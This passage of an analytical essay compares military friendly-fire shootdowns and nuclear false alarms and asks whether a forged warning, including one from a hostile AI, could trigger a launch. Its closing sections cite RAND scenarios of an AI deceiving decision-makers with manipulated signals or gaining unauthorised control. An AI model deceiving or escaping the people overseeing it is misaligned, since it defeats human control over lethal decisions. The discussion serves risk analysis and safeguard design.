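The ship's IFF equipment also had several intermittent faults. It sometimes showed old replies, failed to display Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies with the tracks that the ships had built by combining their radar data. Mode 5 was meant to be more reliable than Mode 4, but it could not help the crew identify an aircraft if the ship did not display the reply.

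Radar coverage was also poor. Gettysburg had to reduce its coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The early-warning plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. As a result, the crew may have had little record of where the jets had come from, although the public accounts do not establish this.

The operators on duty did not know the IFF equipment was failing, because nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. Air Force Times quotes the investigators' finding that "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working contributed to the error.

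This made the lack of a friendly reply look like much stronger evidence than it was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ship's crew sees 20 friendly aircraft for every missile, and that missiles never reply. If the equipment misses 2 per cent of friendly replies, a track without a reply is a missile about 71 per cent of the time. If the equipment misses half of them, the figure falls to about 9 per cent. An operator therefore needs to know whether the equipment works before drawing any conclusion from a missing reply.

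In 2003, the Tornado's crew probably did not know that their transponder had failed.

### From "unknown" to cruise missile

The two Super Hornets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew then took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. It is unclear whether a person or the computer applied each label. If the computer identified the jets as missiles, it misclassified them, as happened with the Tornado. If sailors did, the computer contributed to the error by omitting evidence that would have identified the jets as friendly.

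Correct information was available elsewhere. At 23:25, the carrier group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, where the group had previously seen a cruise missile. Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

According to the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. An order might not have saved the first jet, and the second missile followed within about a minute, so most of the five minutes passed after both missiles had been fired. But a third jet was also at risk, and a crew that still believed it was under attack could have kept firing.

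Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. They also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. David Carlson had also failed to speak up aboard USS Sides in 1988.

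Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigation also criticised over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This makes Gettysburg a better documented case of automation bias than the Tornado, because the investigators concluded that the crew had other evidence and the time to use it. But the crew was also expecting missiles and believed that its own aircraft had landed, so it might have made the same mistake even if it had trusted its equipment less.

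The case also weakens the view that the Navy's practice is safer than the Army's. Gettysburg had a full combat information centre, but its operators had the same false belief about their equipment.

Before the Navy published its findings, American Homefront Project (2025) interviewed an analyst who compared Gettysburg with Vincennes and said that what appears on a screen can be deceptive. The remark fits Gettysburg better than Vincennes, whose consoles correctly showed the airliner climbing.

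### A harsher verdict than in 1988

The Navy's investigators were much harder on Hodges than their predecessors had been on Captain Rogers. They concluded that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. TWZ quotes the phrase with "responsible" instead of "reasonable", but Task & Purpose, Breaking Defense, The Washington Times (2025) and Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* all have "reasonable".

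In 1988, Rear Admiral Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used and the little time he had. The 2024 investigation instead judged Hodges's decision against "the totality of information available" to him. The choice of test could change the verdict. Rogers would have done badly under the 2024 test, because his own ship's computer had the airliner's correct height and code. Hodges would have done better under Fogarty's test if he sincerely believed that cruise missiles were approaching.

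The facts also justify some of the difference, even though the Navy reached its harsher verdict in the case where everyone survived. Rogers had less than a minute for his final decision, whereas the investigators thought the people around Hodges had enough time to prevent the mistake. Hodges was also responsible for defending the aircraft he fired on, and the investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew beforehand.

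The later test is more useful for preventing accidents, because applying it means finding out why correct information did not reach the captain. It is less fair as a measure of personal blame. The investigators wrote that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, partly because of decisions beyond his control. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some responsibility for failing to assess how the risks in the group had accumulated.

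Accounts differ on what happened to Hodges as a result. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him in January 2025, but The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. A senior Navy official told reporters that everyone involved had faced "accountability actions" but declined to publish them. The official said these could range from making someone requalify for a watch to proceedings under military law, according to the Washington Examiner.

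### What the Navy repaired

The Navy discovered that the IFF problem extended beyond Gettysburg and other cruisers. A Navy officer told reporters that it affected ships "across the board" and that the service had worked with industry to fix the software. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

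In December 2025, the officers said the software work was still under way. The Navy has not published test results showing how often ships still lose or misplace an aircraft's reply.

Of the more than 30 Navy surface ships that took part in the fighting, only Gettysburg is publicly known to have shot down an American fighter during it. If many of them had the same fault, the fault alone was not enough to cause a shootdown. On Gettysburg, operators also did not know about the fault, the captain had missed the planning, and the crew wrongly believed that the friendly aircraft were back on deck. Repairing the software would remove the fault, but training and command would still have to address the other conditions.

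Too little is publicly known about near misses to support a firmer conclusion. In its first announcement, US Central Command mentioned only the aircraft that Gettysburg had destroyed, and the public might not have learned about the second missile if the first had also missed.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters just after 7 a.m. on 2 March, which was 11:03 p.m. on 1 March in Washington (CENTCOM, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

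CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the aircraft down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM did not say what kind of weapon the Kuwaitis used or what misled them.

Rogoway (2026), writing for TWZ, relays a more detailed account from the Wall Street Journal, which cited three unnamed sources who knew of the initial reports on the incident. They said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Rogoway could not confirm this, but thought that the visible damage to one aircraft and the survival of all six people suggested small missiles fired from behind. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) discusses footage that appears to support the account. Binnie's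 *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that the claim was still uncorroborated by June.

If the story is right, this case may have little to do with false sensor evidence. A pilot close enough to use short-range missiles in daylight might have been able to see the aircraft, unlike a crew at a console. The pilot could then have misidentified the aircraft by sight, or might have relied on a controller's instructions. According to The Aviationist, the aircraft involved were probably not all connected by Link 16, and nobody outside the investigation knows which IFF modes they were using.

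On 17 June, Iranian state television interviewed three masked men who said they had flown two old F-5 fighters at under 50 feet to bomb Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait. They claimed the raid confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. CENTCOM's reference to attacks by Iranian aircraft fits part of their story, but they could not have known what the Kuwaiti pilot or crew was thinking, and they had an obvious reason to take credit.

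If Iranian fighters were over Kuwait that morning, the Kuwaitis had more reason than usual to suspect a fast jet. Nothing published so far shows whether their displays showed the F-15Es as hostile, as unidentified or, correctly, as American.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026. Two days later, CENTCOM gave a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes this as the American military's first public explanation. CENTCOM added that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had launched several drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces before the incident. The pilot was in good condition, and a full investigation was continuing.

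An unnamed US official confirmed to the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the F-16 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). But it is unclear whether anything hit the aircraft directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*).

CENTCOM has not named the type of aircraft that fired. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a New York Times report from before the statement. The leading theory in that report was that a second F-16 was responsible, and the alternative was an Iranian missile. Iran's armed forces also blamed another F-16, although the semi-official Mehr news agency gave a conflicting account.

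None of this shows what was on the firing pilot's radar display, whether the F-16 answered an IFF query, or whether a controller had called it hostile. Abraham (2026) reported in *Iran war* on 7 December that the military had not released its complete findings. Until it does, the incident cannot be assigned to any of the three kinds of false evidence.

The Pentagon also announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting." The new term covers any attack on US or allied forces by their own side, so it does not indicate whether a person or a machine made the mistake in this case.

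### Which features recur

Five of the shootdowns since 1988 have enough public evidence for a comparison.

| Shootdown | Threat the crew expected | State of links and IFF | Correct or conflicting evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Air attack during a gunfight | Ship's link working; IFF reply probably from another aircraft | Vincennes's own computer; operators on USS Sides |
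| Tornado, 2003 | Iraqi missiles | No direct link to headquarters; aircraft's IFF probably failed | The aircraft's speed |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Iraqi missiles | Headquarters and batteries reinforced the same error | Flight data, according to Alpha Battery's reported experience |
| Flight 752, 2020 | American retaliation | Message to command did not get through | The aircraft's climb; the airport's departures |
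| F/A-18F, 2024 | Houthi missiles | Link 16 degraded; ship's IFF faulty | Friendly tracks seen by the carrier group's lawyer |

In every case, the crew was under attack or had good reason to expect an attack. According to CENTCOM's statements, this was also true of the two incidents in 2026. None of these cases shows a crew firing because of a false reading alone, though this does not mean that false evidence is harmless in peacetime.

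The units were also often new to their surroundings. Vincennes was on its first Gulf patrol, the Patriot battery that hit the Tornado was still waiting for communications equipment, the Iranian crew had just moved its launcher, and Gettysburg had been back with the carrier group for three days. A unit that has recently moved may not yet know what normal traffic looks like or have found the faults in its equipment or links.

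A third common feature is that the aircraft were flying to or from a base, airport or carrier. The Tornado, Lieutenant White's F/A-18 and Gettysburg's targets were returning, and both airliners had just taken off. Near an airfield or carrier, aircraft have to climb, descend and turn, and some will fly straight at the forces defending it. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return routes after 2003. These can reduce the danger, but only if console operators know the routes and know which aircraft are still in the air.

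The 2003 board had also warned about unreliable IFF, poor exchange of tracks between units and too much trust in software. Two decades later, investigators found all three problems aboard Gettysburg, a ship from a different service.

The operators' mistakes were less alike. No later inquiry has found anything like the false report in 1988 that the airliner was diving. The published findings on Flight 752 and Gettysburg also do not describe automatic firing, which may have killed White. In both cases, people decided to fire without an accurate picture of what they were shooting at.

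The shootdowns also differ in how much time was available. The Iranian operator had less than a minute and no contact with his command. Investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown believed there had been enough time to prevent it, but the people who could have acted either did not know anything was wrong or did not speak up.

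## Whether a deliberately forged warning would work the same way

Nobody was trying to deceive the crews of Vincennes, the Patriot batteries or Gettysburg, but some analysts worry about deliberate deception by an adversary. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), which reports on workshops at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a scenario in which commanders launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that have received wrong information. RAND's later study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), considers an AI that deceives decision-makers with "manipulated technical data or signals", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

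Together with the shootdowns, these worries suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Trained crews have fired on false evidence that arose by accident.
2. They acted on what the evidence seemed to show, so it would have had the same effect if somebody had forged it.
3. A capable adversary, including a hostile AI, could produce evidence at least as convincing as those accidents did.
4. People deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons would judge such evidence much as those crews did.

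If the first three premises are true, an adversary could get an air defence crew to fire at the wrong aircraft. The fourth premise extends the danger to nuclear war.

### Forging what an accident produced

Crews have fired on accidental false evidence, but the Vincennes shootdown in 1988 is a weaker example than the Patriot shootdowns in 2003. Vincennes's consoles correctly showed the airliner climbing, and the false report of a dive came from a person. A forger might be able to change what a display shows, but could not count on an operator misreading a correct one. The F-14 code and the missile symbols on the Patriot screens are closer to what a forger would want to supply.

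A forged reading should mislead a crew about as well as an accidentally false one, because nothing on the screen shows why it is there. Vincennes's identification supervisor would have seen the same code 1100 if an enemy had sent it to make the ship fire. That one reading was enough to put "F-14" on the large screen, despite the aircraft's civil code and steady climb.

A forged warning could be less effective against a crew that expects forgeries, since the crew has a reason to doubt signs of an attack. In 1988, though, American commanders feared that hostile aircraft would pose as civilian ones, so they mainly doubted signs that an aircraft was civilian.

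A deceiver who knew what a crew was expecting could also wait to send a false signal until the crew was likely to believe it. Most stray readings probably turn up on quiet days and worry nobody, but the false code happened to reach Vincennes on 3 July during a gunfight, when the crew already feared an attack from Bandar Abbas.

Accidental errors, however, have far more chances to occur. Patriot's two fatal errors occurred over 41,000 coalition sorties, while a forger might get only one try. The forger would have to know what the crew expected and keep the false evidence consistent with everything else the crew could see until someone fired. A failed attempt would also put the defenders on guard, as Lieutenant White's death reportedly did for Echo Battery.

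The argument is therefore fairly convincing for a small crew that is under attack, has authority to fire and depends on one main source of evidence. The shootdowns cannot be used to estimate how often a forgery would succeed, because they leave out any cases in which crews rejected false evidence.

### Why a nuclear launch is a different decision

Captain Rogers could fire on his own authority to save his ship. A nuclear launch needs more people, and they have more kinds of evidence. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, describes how the American system worked at the time.

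Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars tracked the missile itself. Because the two rely on different physical effects, something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts. One of these, the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, also analysed all the sensor data and sent its results to the other three.

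If anything looked threatening, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought there might be a real threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the final step, a "missile attack conference", brought in the president.

According to the senators' figures, officers held 147 display conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Four alarms in that period went further and led to a threat assessment conference. No alarm had ever led to the final step, a missile attack conference.

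Unlike the shootdowns, these figures include the alarms that people rejected, but there were too few alarms to show that the chance of a launch was very low. If all 147 alarms had the same chance of ending in a launch, the fact that none did would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that this chance was below about 2 per cent. For the four serious alarms alone, the limit would be about 53 per cent. The true chance was surely much lower, but the reason for thinking so is the system's design, which required several more steps before a launch.

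### Numbers that made no sense

Well-known false alarms varied greatly in quality. One of the crudest began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's controller still sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's command centre received a warning too.

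Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving warnings of different attacks. A faulty chip had caused the warnings by replacing some of the zeros in NORAD's routine messages with 2s. The chip cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records. The fault recurred three days later, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find it.

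NORAD could not see the false numbers because it had no display of what its equipment was sending to the others. It added such a display after the second alarm.

### Five missiles from a new satellite

The false warning on 26 September 1983 came from a real sensor. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably happened. A Soviet satellite, the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun lined up. High clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite, and its infrared sensor registered the light as the glow of rocket motors. The computer reported one launch and then others, up to five.

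Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that had to confirm such warnings. "I just sat there for a few seconds," he later told the BBC, as quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). He decided that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives two further reasons: Petrov doubted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing. The radars would have been little help at first, because the satellites were meant to extend Soviet warning from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. Even in a real attack, the radars would have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes. During that time, Petrov had to rely on the small number of missiles reported and his doubts about the satellites.

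Investigators later questioned Petrov's conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for a system that had gone into service too early. An officer who expects to be blamed this way has less reason to trust his own doubts.

### A simulated attack on the live display

The false alarm of 9 November 1979 was the closest thing to a test of a good forgery. Software that simulated a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. Nobody meant to deceive the officers on duty, but the data were designed to look real. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the signatures of an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

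Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Jimmy Carter that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The satellites and radars were working normally and showed none. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, so they noticed the contradiction in less than a minute. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. So one display showing a realistic attack failed to convince officers because other evidence contradicted it.

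Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, and his account may understate how seriously the warning was taken. According to another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with a dismissal in under six minutes. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for nuclear forces. The records agree that the president's airborne command post took off without him and ten fighters were launched.

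One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, described it to the former CIA director Robert Gates, who recounts it in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at 3 a.m. to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

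The Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because that alarm began shortly before 3 a.m., and 2,200 is a number that a chip turning zeros into twos might produce. If so, even a crude false alarm could convince a senior official like Brzezinski, who heard it by telephone and could not see that the displays disagreed. Rogers similarly did not see the altitude on his operators' consoles.

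### A real rocket over Norway

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a real object and misidentified it, much as the Patriot computer did with the Tornado. The object was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice of the launch, but it apparently never reached the radar operators.

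Forden and colleagues explain why the rocket looked like a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines. By the time it rose above the radar's horizon, its speed and height matched those of a Trident on its second stage. A burnt-out stage trailed at about the right distance, and the rocket dropped its nose cone at a similar point. It was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A Trident carrying several warheads could have blinded the radars with a pattern of high-altitude nuclear explosions before a larger attack.

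Russia's satellites could see the American missile fields and showed no launches, but an attack from submarines was still possible. The Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Yet a Trident missile fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected it. Russian commanders either never thought a decision was that urgent or were prepared to wait.

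Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin said the day after the launch that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and the 2000 article by Forden, Podvig and Postol accepts that Yeltsin was directly involved. Podvig has since changed his view. He said in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that the warning was very unlikely to have reached Yeltsin, and he found it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene the day after the launch. He rated the danger at 3 out of 10.

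| Alarm | What the machine showed | Who doubted it | Evidence against it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A full Soviet attack | Officers at SAC, the Pentagon and NORAD | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Under six minutes, according to Brown |
| June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Staff at all the command posts | No sensor detections; illogical and conflicting numbers | Minutes |
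| September 1983 | Five American missiles | Petrov | Too few missiles; an unproven satellite system; nothing on radar | About 15 minutes before radar could have confirmed an attack |
| January 1995 | One rocket resembling a Trident | Russian officers, and possibly Yeltsin | No launches from American missile fields; a course away from Russia | About ten minutes |

### How much comfort to take from the rejected alarms

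These alarms are a selected sample too, because if somebody had launched missiles in response to one, few people might have been left to study it. Governments also keep alarms secret. The public learned only in 2012 that the US system had produced a third false alert in the spring of 1980, on 28 May.

Some of the false evidence was also unconvincing. A competent forger would not have shown Petrov only five missiles or sent different numbers to different American command posts. The simulated attack of 1979 best answers this objection, because it looked convincing and still failed. But it appeared only on displays that used NORAD's processed data, while the satellites and radars continued to show no attack.

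Separate sensors protect much better against accidents than against someone trying to fool them all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the satellites and the radars each produce a convincing false attack on one day in 1,000. If their faults are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. But a deceiver who has already corrupted the satellites might have one chance in ten of corrupting the radars too. Requiring both sensors to agree would then make an accidental false alarm 1,000 times less likely, but a deliberate one only ten times less likely.

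Corrupting both would still be very difficult, because the deceiver would have to make systems that work on different principles show the same attack, with matching numbers and times, to several command posts whose officers can telephone one another. The false attack would also have to last until someone ordered a launch.

The surest protection against a forged warning is to wait for evidence that nobody can fake on a screen. Podvig says standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. A false warning alone cannot trick a government that follows such a rule into launching, but the government has to be confident that enough of its weapons and commanders would survive a real attack.

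### Tension and short warning

The nuclear case looks more like the Vincennes case when leaders already expect an attack. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have had worse results during a serious confrontation with Moscow, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time.

A deceiver would prefer to wait for a crisis, when a forged warning would be more believable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000. If the odds that day were one to 10 million, they rise to only one to 10,000, and an officer should assume that the machine is wrong. If a crisis had already raised the odds to one to 1,000, the same warning makes them even.

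Petrov's case shows that high tension does not always lead people to accept a false warning. He rejected one less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, when Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion.

A short warning time takes away the chance to check whether an attack is real. Hart and Goldwater give a flight time of about 30 minutes for land-based missiles and say submarine-launched ones could arrive sooner. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. Brown says American officers needed almost six minutes to dismiss the 1979 alarm, even with good sensors and no crisis.

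Military plans can make the time pressure worse. The nuclear equivalent of the 1988 order that American ships in the Gulf should not "absorb a first attack" was launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's can destroy them. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, excerpted by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, argued that including launch under attack in American war plans weakened the earlier safeguard of confirming that an attack was real.

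A false warning could be dangerous even if it didn't convince a president. In June 1980, SAC's crews responded to one by starting their engines, because bombers had to be ready to escape. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see such an alert and respond with one of their own. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. Soviet officers would then be reacting to accurate sensor reports of American preparations that a false warning had set off.

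Later instructions required SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. This made it harder for one bad source to trigger an alert, but it would somewhat delay the response to a real attack.

### What recent work on AI concludes

In a 2025 study, RAND examined three ways that AI might lead to nuclear use: governments could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control. RAND found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", as quoted by The Sociable.

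That conclusion is about extinction, which would be much harder to cause than a nuclear launch. Michael Vermeer, whose RAND team did the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. This would be true however the war began, so it doesn't show whether a forged warning could start one. Neither Vermeer's article nor The Sociable's summary mentions Vincennes or the Patriot shootdowns.

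AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader will hand a launch decision to a machine, and that the real danger is AI making people more likely to choose war, through arms races, misperception and faster weapons. Manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, for example, could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. It also notes that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state. This is weak evidence about missile warnings, since a leader can react to a picture online without anyone checking it against a satellite or radar. The article's historical examples of misperception come from the First World War, the Cold War and Iraq, and do not include the shootdowns.

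New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), written three days after the Kuwait shootdowns, cites the 2003 Patriot cases and the Gettysburg case as warnings about relying on advanced weapons. It does not mention Vincennes. It focuses on human and machine error and does not argue that someone could cause such errors deliberately.

Other recent work treats AI as both a risk and a possible help. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time, but could also report attacks that are not happening, and uses Petrov's alarm as its example. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) write that commercial technology could open new pathways to nuclear use but could also increase confidence in warnings.

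Confidence in a warning helps only if the warning is reliable. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using AI throughout nuclear command could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive, even if people still make the final decision. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest one way this might happen. Officers caught those errors because they could compare NORAD's processed warning with data that came directly from the sensors. If an AI combined the satellite and radar data before anyone saw them, one corrupted result could look like agreement between two independent sources. Officers could check that result only if they could still see the original data.
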